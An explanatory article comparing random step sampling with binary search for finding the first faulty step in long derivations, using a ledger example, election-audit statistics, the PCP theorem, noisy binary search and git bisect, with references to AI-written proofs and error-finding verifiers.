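# Binary search versus random sampling for finding the faulty step in a long derivation

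## The problem of checking a derivation too long to read

A derivation is a sequence of steps from premises or inputs to a conclusion. Examples include a mathematical proof, a tax calculation, the run of a computer program and the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. A checker can read all of a short derivation, but when there are thousands of steps and each takes an expert several minutes, the checker can test only a small part. The checker can test steps picked at random, or use binary search, which tests the middle of the derivation, works out which half must contain a fault, and repeats the test on that half. The two methods differ in what the checker must know beforehand, how much work they take and how they fail.

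The choice between binary search and random sampling matters in practice now that machines write long texts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. Yet it would be far too expensive to have experts read a whole contract to produce one training label, a verdict from which the model can learn.

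In an extreme case, OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof is 1,147 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose. The company had it by September 9 but, according to the announcement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, postponed release "given the length and complexity of the work" until it also had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify the logic of a proof. Five outside physicists then vetted the result and confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the prose proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The significance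 of the result is still disputed, and the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejects the claim that it solves half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory.

If a derivation is written in Lean, a computer can check every step, so no one has to choose which steps to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he said a printout would be far too long for any human to check. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after running several independent checkers on all of it.

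However, a formal check covers only the formal text. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the vetting committee's statement, says that the difficulty for a problem like Yang–Mills is establishing that the theorem proved is the theorem announced. The first formal theorem that OpenAI offered was slightly too weak, and the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Most long derivations, such as contracts, plans, physics solutions and a model's reasoning in prose, have no formal version, so each check on them requires the judgement of a person or another model.

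### Steps, states and two kinds of check

The intermediate state at any point in a derivation is everything established so far that later steps rely on. In a program run, it is the contents of memory. In a proof, it is the results that the rest of the argument will use. Each step turns one state into the next.

An account ledger of 1,024 lines is an example of a long derivation. Each line adds one payment to a running total, so each line is a step and the total after it is the intermediate state. The clerk made one mistake, at line 700, when adding a payment of 365 to a total of 48,210 and writing 48,675 instead of 48,575. Every later addition is correct, so every later total is also 100 too high.

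| Line | Total before | Payment | Total written | True total | Step check | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 699 | 48,126 | 84 | 48,210 | 48,210 | passes | passes |
| 700 | 48,210 | 365 | 48,675 | 48,575 | fails | fails |
| 701 | 48,675 | 120 | 48,795 | 48,695 | passes | fails |
| 1,024 | 71,283 | 57 | 71,340 | 71,240 | passes | fails |

A step check tests whether one step follows from the state before it. Here the checker adds the payment to the previous total and compares the result with the new total. The check does not test whether the previous total was itself right, which is why line 701 passes.

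A state check tests whether an intermediate state is right without rereading the steps that led to it. For the ledger, suppose the bank keeps its own record of the balance and will disclose it for any line on request. The checker asks for the balance after line 701, and the bank's answer, 48,695, shows that the ledger is wrong at that point. Adding up the first 701 payments again would show the same thing but save no work.

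A faulty step is one that does not follow from the state before it. The ledger has only one, at line 700, so that is also its first faulty step. A step check fails there and passes at the other 1,023 lines. A state check passes at the first 699 lines and fails at the remaining 325.

The work of checking a step doesn't have to grow with the length of the derivation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a step of an ordinary computation reads only a fixed number of earlier entries, however long the computation has run. Mathematical reasoning in prose is similar. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it, then checks each step for logical consistency against those premises alone. State checks are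 harder to get because they need an independent source for the correct state, such as the bank's record, and in ordinary prose it can be unclear what the state is.

### Detecting a fault and locating it

Detecting a fault means showing that a derivation goes wrong somewhere. Locating the faulty step is a separate task, which researchers who study language models call error localization.

If the premises are true and every step follows from the state before it, then every state in the derivation is right, including the conclusion. A wrong conclusion reached from true premises therefore implies at least one faulty step. One faulty step is the step that produced the earliest wrong state, because it led from a right state to a wrong one, and no valid step does that.

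Searching for a faulty step works only if both the inputs and the verdict on the conclusion are reliable. A clerk who correctly adds up a mistyped list of payments gets a wrong total without making a faulty step. A conclusion that disagrees with an official answer may also be right. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions, and judged the supplied answer incorrect or unphysical in 16.

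A correct final answer does not show that every step is correct. If the ledger's clerk had also written 100 too little at line 900, the final total would have been correct despite two faulty lines. Such cases are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models of the time (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions, and then labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step.

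Most of those 24 false steps did little harm. Eight were in reasoning that the model later abandoned or repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their correct answer. Part of one problem asked whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge of a violin. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases. Amplitude was the wrong quantity, but the frequency does fall because the mute adds mass.

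A checker that compares only the final answer with the known correct one detects most of the faulty solutions in this collection, but it cannot locate the faulty step in any of them. It flags all 83 wrong answers, misses the 24 hidden errors and raises no false alarms. Yeadon and colleagues put its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed) at 0.888, where guessing would give 0.5.

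*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) avoids this difficulty by counting a step as correct if at least one solution with a correct answer contains it. Under that definition, a right answer rules out an incorrect step, and the violin solution is faultless. The definition can be used to score steps by whether the answer can still be reached, but it is no use to a checker who wants to know whether the argument holds.

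### Why the first faulty step matters

The 324 lines after line 700 have wrong totals, but none of them contains a mistake. Sending the clerk back to line 701 would not help, because the addition there is correct. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "native error" for a mistake in the step itself and "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a wrong earlier one. Repair has to begin with the native error. Once the clerk corrects line 700, redoing the same 324 additions gives the right totals.

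The first faulty step makes a good training label because people are more likely to agree on it than on the steps that follow. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions, models have to find only the earliest error. Its example is a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2. People can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are correct, but they disagree far less about the step that produced the 2. Labelling only up to the first error also takes less work. In the second phase of labelling for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people stopped at the first step they marked as bad in a model's solution.

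Papers differ on how to label the steps after an error. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) marked the first significant error, and every later step was labeled "incorrect". Under that rule, 324 sound additions in the ledger would be labeled incorrect. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols in biology, an early error does not automatically make the unchanged later steps erroneous, and a single protocol can have several error labels. The second rule matches the definition of a faulty step used here, but it requires someone to judge every step.

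The first faulty step is not necessarily the one that made the conclusion wrong. Yeadon and colleagues record it anyway, since picking the most consequential error would require a further, less reliable judgement about what caused what. Definitions of a faulty step also differ. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete, and *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels the first unjustified step, which can come earlier. Over three successive versions of its verifier, a model trained to find errors in solutions, the number of flags placed before the *ProcessBench* reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The difference in definitions is the suspected cause, but nobody has tested this directly, and only the last two versions share training data.

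### Two ways to spend a few checks

Random step sampling applies a step check to steps chosen at random. It needs no state checks and no prior knowledge that the conclusion is wrong, so it suits a derivation that nobody yet has reason to doubt, including one that reaches a right conclusion by a bad argument. A failed check both detects and locates a fault, though not necessarily the first one. However, random sampling often misses a single fault in a long derivation. Ten random draws from the ledger have only about one chance in a hundred of including line 700, and if they miss it, the checker has seen ten correct additions and learned very little. The odds improve with more draws or more faulty steps.

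Binary search, or bisection, uses state checks to find the faulty step in a derivation whose premises are right and whose conclusion is known to be wrong. The checker asks the bank for the balance after line 512 and finds that the ledger agrees, so the totals must go wrong later. After line 768 they disagree, so the error lies between the two lines. Each answer halves the range, and ten checks leave only line 700. Programmers have long used the method. research!rsc's *Hash-Based Bisect Debugging in Compilers and Runtimes* (2024) retells a story that Jon Bentley published in 1983 about Roy Weil, who had to find one bad card in a deck of about a thousand punched cards. He could recognise it only by running some of the cards through a program for several minutes and looking for an absurd answer. His predecessors had tried a few cards at a time, but Weil found the bad card in ten runs. The search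 is this fast only if every state check is right, since one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half. Bisection also can't be used on the violin solution, which has no wrong conclusion to start from.

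## Checking randomly chosen steps

In random step sampling, the checker picks m of a derivation's n steps at random. The checker judges each chosen step using only that step and the state before it, and records a pass or a fail.

Checking randomly chosen steps doesn't require a conclusion known to be wrong or a second party to argue against the author. The checks are also independent, so sixty people can do sixty of them in the time it takes to do one, whereas in binary search each question depends on the answer to the previous one.

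The checker has to draw the steps at random after the author has finished the derivation. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, worked out the mathematics for elections, in which officials hand-count the paper ballots from a random sample of precincts and compare them with the electronic totals. They assume an adversary who has tampered with some precincts and wants to escape detection. If he has to act before the draw, it makes no difference which precincts he picks, since every precinct is equally likely to be drawn. Likewise, an author can't make a faulty step less likely to be drawn by hiding it in a dull passage.

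A reviewer who suspects particular steps can check those first and then check a random sample of the rest. Aslam and colleagues recommend this order for election audits in which a losing candidate may choose some of the precincts. They size the random sample as if the candidate's picks had no chance of finding fraud, because nobody knows how likely those picks are to find it.

### The chance of hitting a faulty step

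Suppose k of the n steps are faulty. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m steps out of n. Every choice is equally likely, and C(n − k, m) of them contain only sound steps. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty step is therefore

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m).

With a single fault, the chance of catching it is m/n. To have a 95% chance of catching one bad line in the ledger of 1,024, the checker has to test 973 lines, nearly all of them. The number of lines needed falls quickly when there are more faults.

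| Faulty lines among 1,024 | Checks for a 95% chance of a hit | Share of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 973 | 95% |
| 2 | 795 | 78% |
| 5 | 461 | 45% |
| 10 | 264 | 26% |
| 50 | 59 | 6% |
| 100 | 29 | 3% |

Aslam and colleagues give a formula for these numbers that an election official can work out on a pocket calculator. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of k faults in n lines, the sample size is (n − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)), rounded up. With fifty faults in 1,024 lines, that is 999.5 × 0.0582, or 58.1, so the checker needs to sample 59 lines. Aslam and colleagues prove that the formula never gives too small a sample, and in their tests the sample was never more than one line too large.

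For a fixed share of faulty steps, the number of random checks needed hardly depends on the derivation's length. If one step in twenty is faulty, about sixty checks give a 95% chance of finding a faulty step, whether the derivation has a thousand steps or a million. If a derivation of a million steps has only one faulty step, the same chance requires 950,000 checks.

If k of the n steps are faulty, a checker who draws steps one at a time at random finds a faulty one after (n + 1)/(k + 1) draws on average, which is about 20 draws with fifty faults in the ledger and about 512 with one. Reading from line 1 onwards would take just as long on average if the faults were scattered at random, and it would find the first faulty step instead of an arbitrary one. But a random order works equally well when the faults are not scattered at random, for example because the clerk got tired towards the end.

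A fault found by sampling is usually not the first in the derivation. Each of the k faulty steps is equally likely to be drawn first, so the first one drawn has a 1/k chance of being the earliest, or 2% when there are fifty. Catching several faults and taking the earliest helps only a little, because the chance that a sample of m steps includes the first faulty step is m/n however many other faults there are. For 59 checks, that is less than 6%. A checker who needs the first faulty step has to read the lines before the hit, starting from the top. This is quick with fifty scattered faults, since the first is at about line 20 on average, but with only two it can mean reading hundreds of lines.

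### Checkers that make mistakes

These formulas assume that every check gives the right verdict. Aslam and colleagues assume this too, although they mention that hand recounts in New Hampshire typically differed from the machine count by 0.5% to 1.0%. Judging whether a sentence of an argument follows from the previous ones is harder than counting ballots.

Suppose a checker flags 90% of faulty steps (its sensitivity) and 5% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). If it tests the whole ledger, it has a 90% chance of flagging line 700, and on average it also flags about 51 of the 1,023 sound lines. A flagged line therefore has only about a 1.7% chance (0.9 in 52) of being the real fault. Testing a smaller random sample doesn't change this percentage, because sampling leaves out sound and faulty lines in the same proportion on average. More faults would raise it. With fifty faulty lines, the checker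 would raise about 45 correct flags and 49 false ones, so nearly half would be right.

False alarms also make it harder to tell whether there is a fault at all. Even a perfect ledger would be flagged at least once in 59 such checks about 95% of the time, so one flag is almost no evidence of a mistake. Someone has to recheck the flagged lines. The table shows how much checking this takes when the checker tests the whole ledger and its mistakes on repeated checks of a line are independent.

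| When the checker reports a line | Average number of checks | Chance of reporting line 700 | Sound lines reported, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one flag | 1,024 | 90% | 51 |
| After two flags in a row | 1,076 | 81% | 2.6 |
| After three flags in a row | 1,079 | 73% | 0.1 |
| After two flags out of three checks | 2,145 | 97% | 7.4 |

Rechecking the flagged lines adds only 52 checks, about 5% more work, and removes nearly all the false alarms. But the real fault also has to be flagged again each time, so every further recheck makes it more likely that the checker misses it. Requiring two flags out of three checks avoids this problem but doubles the work, because every line needs at least two checks.

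An expert who makes no mistakes could do the second check instead. At five minutes a line, checking 52 lines would take a little over four hours. The chance of finding the fault would still be only 90%, because the expert never sees a line that the first checker passed.

The assumption that repeated checks make errors independently is doubtful. If a language model misreads a line because of its wording, it may well misread it the same way again, in which case repeating the check removes few false alarms. A different checker is more useful for the second check, as long as it tends to make mistakes on different lines.

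### What a clean sample supports

If the checker is reliable, a sample with no faults puts an upper limit on the share of faulty steps. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained this limit to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. After sixty clean checks, up to 5% of the ledger's lines, or about 51, could be wrong. After three hundred, the exact formula gives a limit of eight.

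One faulty step can make the conclusion of a proof or a sum wrong, so such a limit is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. Suppose a checker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the ledger contains exactly one bad line and a 50% chance that it contains none. After 59 clean checks, the chance of a bad line is still 48.5%.

Elections are different because a few bad precincts may not change the result. Aslam and colleagues consider a candidate who won by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size. They assume that a cheat would not shift more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, since a larger shift would look suspicious. Moving 20% of a precinct's votes from one candidate to the other changes the margin there by 40 percentage points, so the cheat would have had to corrupt at least ten precincts to change the winner. The audit therefore only has to be able to find a bad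 precinct if there are at least ten, and a sample of 103 is enough for that. If the law required only a 1% sample, officials would check four precincts and would miss the fraud about nine times in ten.

To apply the same reasoning to a derivation, the checker has to know how many faulty steps the conclusion can withstand. An average of several hundred measurements may hardly change if three of them are wrong. The conclusion of a chain of deductions usually can't withstand even one faulty step, and in that case, as Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update*, random search is reliable only if the argument is small enough for the search to find a single flaw.

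Sampling also works well when one cause produces many faults. If the clerk misreads every handwritten 7 as a 1, a few dozen checks will probably reveal the problem. Sampling is also good for estimating how often a model makes bad steps, as long as the checker corrects for false alarms. In the example above, a 5% false-alarm rate would make a model that never errs appear to get one step in twenty wrong.

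### Spreading one fault over the whole text

Random sampling misses a single fault because the fault is in only one place. In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed how to rewrite a proof so that an error appears almost everywhere. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains how a reviewer can test a proof in this format by reading a few randomly chosen bits.

The method first translates the claim that a statement has a proof of a given length into a logical formula, which is a long list of clauses that each involve three true-or-false variables. All the clauses can be satisfied at once exactly when the statement has such a proof, so the author can present a list of values for the variables as evidence. If the evidence is bad, at least one clause fails, and anyone can confirm this by reading that clause's three values.

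So far, the reviewer is no better off than the ledger's checker, because some formulas that cannot be satisfied have an assignment of values that satisfies every clause but one. A reviewer who tests one random clause out of n then has only a 1/n chance of finding the unsatisfied one.

Under the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proofs can be written in a better format, in which the reviewer reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is, and has at least a fixed chance of rejecting any supposed proof of a false statement. If that chance were one half, five independent tests would miss a false statement with probability at most 1/32. Proofs in this format are longer, but their length grows only polynomially with the length of the original.

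One proof of the theorem increases the share of failing constraints in rounds. The proof treats each variable as a point and each constraint as a line joining the two variables it relates. In the rewritten text, the entry for a point also gives claimed values for all nearby points. Each new constraint covers a path of several lines, and tests whether the entries at the two ends agree with each other and satisfy the old constraints along the path. An old constraint that fails lies on many paths, so it now makes many new constraints fail. If the author hides the failure by writing different values in different entries, comparing the entries reveals the conflict.

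The entries are now longer, so another rewriting step shortens them. Each round at least doubles the share of failing constraints, up to a fixed level, and lengthens the text by at most a constant factor. If one constraint in 1,024 fails at the start, about ten rounds are enough to reach that level.

The guarantee applies to false statements, so a bad argument for a true statement, such as the violin solution, may go undetected. It also requires a claim in a formal language. If an author has a complete formal proof, a computer can usually check every line anyway, as with the Riemann Hypothesis.

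The PCP theorem does not help with contracts, plans and other texts whose steps rest on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that results of this kind need tasks with a mathematically precise definition, whereas human judgement is a black box. A person can say whether a passage is acceptable, but there is no known set of rules behind the answer that could be translated into clauses. They cite work from 1994 showing that the theorem is false when a computation may consult a black box.

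Suppose a lawyer would accept every clause of a 1,024-clause contract except number 700, and a checker can ask the lawyer only a few questions. A dishonest prover can submit exactly the text that would be correct if the lawyer accepted every clause, so examining the text alone can't reveal the problem. The checker has to ask the lawyer about clause 700, and without a hint about where to look, needs 973 questions for a 95% chance of asking about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by adding a second prover, who competes with the first and can point to the clause.

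## Binary search for the first faulty step

A checker who knows that the conclusion is wrong and can check intermediate states can find the faulty step without a hint about where to look. In the 1,024-line ledger, binary search finds the bad line with ten state checks and one step check.

In a derivation of n steps, the checker tracks a position `good`, where the state is correct, and a position `bad`, where the state is wrong. At the start, `good` is 0 (the premises) and `bad` is n (the conclusion).

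```
good = 0
bad = n
while bad - good > 1:
    middle = (good + bad) / 2, rounded down
    if the state after step middle passes a state check:
        good = middle
    else:
        bad = middle
apply a step check to step bad
```

The loop ends when the two positions are next to each other. For the ledger, the checker asks the bank for these balances:

| Check | Balance after line | Result | Lines that remain |
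|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | passes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | fails | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | passes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | fails | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | passes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | passes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | passes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | fails | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | passes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | passes | 700 |

The step check on line 700 then fails, which confirms the result. If line 700 had passed, something the checker relied on would have to be wrong, and the line where the search ended would be a clue to what. If the opening balance is wrong, every state check fails and the search ends at line 1. If the ledger is correct after all, every state check passes and the search ends at line 1,024.

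Each check halves the range, so the number of checks is log2 n, rounded up. A million steps take twenty checks. No other choice of states can guarantee a result with fewer checks, because each combination of yes-or-no answers can identify only one step. Ten checks, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 steps.

Several people checking at once can find the faulty step sooner by splitting the range into more than two parts. If 31 people each check one balance, spaced 32 lines apart, they narrow the ledger to 32 lines in one round and find the bad line in a second. This takes two rounds instead of ten, but 62 checks instead of ten.

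### Why the search ends at a faulty step

The state at `good` is right at the start, and the checker only moves `good` to a state that has passed. Likewise, the state at `bad` is always wrong. When the search ends, a right state comes directly before a wrong one. No valid step leads from a right state to a wrong one, so the step between them is faulty. This holds however many faults there are.

However, the step that the search finds isn't necessarily the first faulty one. This depends on whether the property that the checker tests is monotone, meaning that once it turns from yes to no along the derivation, it never turns back. "The first i steps contain no fault" is monotone, because adding more steps can't remove a fault. "State i is right" is not monotone. Two errors can cancel, or a valid step can wipe out the effect of an earlier mistake, as in this calculation, which starts from 40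 and has two faults:

| Step | Operation | Written | Correct | Step check | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 25 | 65 | 65 | passes | passes |
| 2 | double | 135 | 130 | fails | fails |
| 3 | round to the nearest hundred | 100 | 100 | passes | passes |
| 4 | add 60 | 160 | 160 | passes | passes |
| 5 | halve | 80 | 80 | passes | passes |
| 6 | add 37 | 127 | 117 | fails | fails |
| 7 | double | 254 | 234 | passes | fails |
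| 8 | subtract 4 | 250 | 230 | passes | fails |

The search checks state 4, which passes, then state 6, which fails, then state 5, which passes. It identifies step 6 as faulty, although the first faulty step is step 2. Correcting step 6 gives the right answer, 230, but leaves the mistake at step 2 uncorrected.

If the premises are right, a failed state check proves that there is a fault at or before that point, but a passed check doesn't prove that the earlier steps are correct. Moving `bad` therefore always keeps the first fault in the search range, while moving `good` can exclude it. The search is guaranteed to find the first fault only if a wrong state never becomes right again, as in the ledger with its single mistake. If wrong states can become right again, someone who wants the first error as a training label has to read every step before the one the search found.

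The search may also miss the fault that made the conclusion wrong. If the rounding had come at step 5 instead of step 3, states 2 to 4 would all have been wrong, so the search would have ended at step 2. Correcting that step would not have changed the final answer.

### A judge who has to read the steps

If a derivation has no independent source like the bank's record, a judge has to read the steps.

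The judge reads 512 steps to check the first half for a fault, then 256 for the next range, and so on, for a total of 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 steps wherever the fault is. Reading in order and stopping at the first fault takes about 512 steps on average, and 700 in this case. Binary search also doesn't help a careful reader, because anyone who has read 512 lines closely enough to know that there is a mistake usually knows which line it is in. It could only help a judge who can tell that a passage is wrong but not where.

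Judging each half on its own can also miss a fault that involves both. Suppose clause 200 of a contract defines a month as thirty days, and clause 700 relies on calendar months. Each half is consistent on its own, so a judge who sees one half at a time won't find the conflict.

research!rsc describes the same problem in a compiler, the program that translates source code for a computer to run. A test fails only if the compiler optimises two particular functions, cos and sin, which are in different halves of a list of ten. Optimising either half alone makes the test pass. The solution is to always start from the top of the list and vary only how far down to go. The test passes with the first five functions, fails with the first seven and passes with the first six, so the seventh, sin, is one of the culprits. For a derivation, this means checking the state after all the steps so far and never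 a segment by itself.

### When some answers are wrong

One wrong answer makes the search end at the wrong step. If each of ten state checks has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Checking the step where the search ends usually reveals whether an earlier verdict was wrong. If the bank gives a wrong balance for line 512, the checker concludes that the ledger is already wrong there. All the later checks pass, and the search ends at line 512, where the addition is correct. If the bank instead wrongly confirms the total after line 768, all the later checks fail and the search ends at line 769. In both cases the search ends next to the state with the wrong verdict, so the checker should recheck the states on both sides of the final step before starting again.

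A simple way to prevent such errors is to check every state several times and take the majority verdict.

| Checks per state | Total checks | Chance that a majority verdict is right | Chance of finding line 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 97.2% | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 99.1% | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 99.7% | 97% |

Longer derivations need more repetitions because the search has more chances to go wrong. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, calculate that the number of repetitions per state has to grow with log log n. This growth is very slow, but majority voting also wastes information by treating a vote of three to two the same as a vote of five to nothing.

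### Keeping a probability for every step

Mathematicians first studied searches with wrong answers as a guessing game. According to *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002), Alfréd Rényi described a version with random errors in 1961. In Stanisław Ulam's later version, one player thinks of a number up to a million, the other asks yes-or-no questions, and the first may lie once or twice. Without lies, twenty questions are enough. With one possible lie, and only questions of the form "is it smaller than a?", the questioner needs 25. A state check is a question of this form, because it asks whether the fault lies at or before a given step.

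For random errors, a better method than voting is to track the probability that each line is the faulty one, never ruling any line out completely. At the start, all 1,024 lines have the same probability. The checker tests the state at the median, the point with half of the probability on each side. If checks are wrong 10% of the time and the state fails, the checker multiplies the probability of every line up to that point by 0.9 and of every later line by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the state passes, the checker swaps the two factors.

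Suppose the first check, at line 512, wrongly fails. The second half, which contains line 700, keeps a probability of 10%. The next check is at the new median, about line 284, and the state there passes, as do the states at lines 411 and 481. If the ledger went wrong before line 512, the error would now probably have to be in the last few lines before it, so the probability of the second half rises to 58%. The fifth check is at about line 585, in the half that plain binary search would have permanently discarded.

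*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces the rule of testing the median to Horstein, who used it to send a number over an unreliable line when the sender can see what the receiver has received. The connection with communication also explains the cost. An answer that is always right provides one bit of information, and picking out one line from 1,024 takes ten bits. An answer with error rate e provides at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e). The search therefore takes roughly

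log2(n) / (1 − H(e))

checks. For e = 0.1, each answer is worth 0.53 bits, and the ledger takes about 19 checks.

This doesn't include the checks that it takes to become confident in the result. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give a formula that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974. For a chance δ of ending at the wrong place, the expected number of checks is at most

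(log2 n + log2(1/δ) + log2((1 − e)/e)) / (1 − H(e)).

This comes to about 33 checks for a 95% chance of finding line 700, whereas taking the majority of five uses 50 checks and succeeds 92% of the time. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that every method needs an extra term of this kind, although the smallest possible term is lower than Burnashev and Zigangirov's.

| Error rate | Success of plain search with 10 checks | log2(n) / (1 − H(e)) | Expected checks for 95% confidence, at most |
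|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 14 | 26 |
| 10% | 35% | 19 | 33 |
| 20% | 11% | 36 | 59 |
| 30% | 3% | 84 | 131 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 344 | 513 |

At an error rate of 40%, binary search may take as many checks as a careful reader would need, on average, starting from line 1.

The checker can start with unequal probabilities. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) show in *Noisy searching* that the entropy of the starting distribution, the average number of bits needed to name the faulty step, then replaces log2 n in the main term. If the checker thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault is in one of ten suspicious lines, the entropy is 7.7 bits instead of ten, which saves about four checks at an error rate of 10%. Dereniowski and colleagues also found an error in a widely cited paper by Ben-Or and Hassidim, which treated the answers in one part of the range as independent although the checker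 chooses where to ask based on earlier answers.

The error rate may also differ from state to state. In a long numerical calculation, for example, a small mistake may become noticeable only after many steps. Karp and Kleinberg allow for this by assuming only that the chance of one of the two answers rises along the sequence, at an unknown rate. They search for the place where this chance crosses a chosen level. In a derivation, this is where the judge begins to notice the mistake, which may be well after the faulty step.

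Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms are close to the best possible in theory, but Gretta and Price estimate that these algorithms need more checks than simple repetition unless the sequence has more than about 10^(10^11) positions. Gretta and Price's algorithm needed fewer checks than repetition in tests with a thousand positions or more, and less than half as many with a billion positions.

### When repeating a check repeats the mistake

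All these check counts assume independent errors. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of states but always gives the same verdict on the same state. Taking the majority of five verdicts then takes 50 checks and still finds line 700 only 35% of the time. Keeping probabilities doesn't solve this either, because treating five identical wrong answers as independent shifts the odds toward the wrong side by a factor of 9^5, or 59,049.

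Pelc describes games of this kind, in which a permanent defect in a piece of testing equipment causes the error, so repeating a question is useless. The player can often still find the number by asking about different sets of numbers. State checks offer less choice, because they only reveal whether the fault is at or before a given step. If the total after line 699 always appears wrong, the ledger looks exactly like one with its first mistake at line 699, and a step check on that line can distinguish the two, but no number of state checks can.

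A checker who doubts a judge's verdict on line 512 should ask about lines 511 and 513 instead of asking about 512 again. This works if the judge's errors on neighbouring lines are unrelated. A judge who has misunderstood a symbol will probably misjudge every state that contains it, in which case checking the neighbours doesn't help.

Non-random errors are also harder to tolerate in principle. If errors are independent, a search can succeed at any error rate below 50%. Pelc reports that if any third of the answers may be wrong, no strategy is certain to find the target among five or more numbers.

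### Finding the change that broke a program

Software developers use binary search to find which change broke a program. Each saved version is a state, and each change is a step. To check a state, a developer builds that version and tests it, without having to read the changes. This takes the same time however many changes came before. research!rsc mentions two descriptions of the method from the late 1990s, one by Brian Ness and Viet Ngo of Cray Research and one by Larry McVoy, who wrote instructions for finding bugs in Linux "if you know nothing about kernel hacking".

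Git, the most popular system for storing versions, has a command for this called `git bisect`. research!rsc describes using it on the programming language Go, after a test that had passed with an older release began to fail. The first midpoint left 1,360 versions to search, and eleven more tests identified the change, a rewrite of Go's timers by Russ Cox, who wrote the post. His script reported versions that couldn't be built as inconclusive, so the search didn't count them as good or bad.

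In *Theoretical analysis of git bisect*, Courtiel, Dorbec and Lecoq (2023) assume that a bug, once introduced, persists in every later version, which makes "this version works" monotone. Binary search is optimal if the history is a straight line, but developers often work on separate branches and merge them later. If a single version merges n − 1 independent branches, a developer may have to test all of them, because a test on one branch reveals nothing about the others. Similarly, if a theorem follows from a thousand lemmas, none of which uses another, a reader may have to check every lemma. For histories in which each merge joins only two branches, they prove that `git bisect` never needs more than about 1.71 times the optimal number of tests in large projects.

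A flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version, can give wrong answers. In the Go example, the bug made the test fail only some of the time, so a broken version could pass, but any failure showed that the bug was present. Cox ran the test five times on each version and marked the version as broken if any run failed. If a bug shows up in half of all runs, a broken version passes five times in a row about 3% of the time.

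Reruns can be slow. *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes a case in which ten rounds would have taken about four days, and one unlucky pass could have cast doubt on all the versions that had seemed good. It proposes keeping a probability for each version, so that earlier test runs still count when the search has to go back.

*Robust Git Bisect*, a tool adapted from one of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms, also keeps a weight for each version. According to its own figures for noisy tests, plain `git bisect` found the right change 31.8% of the time with about 16 tests, while the tool found it 99.5% of the time with about 30.

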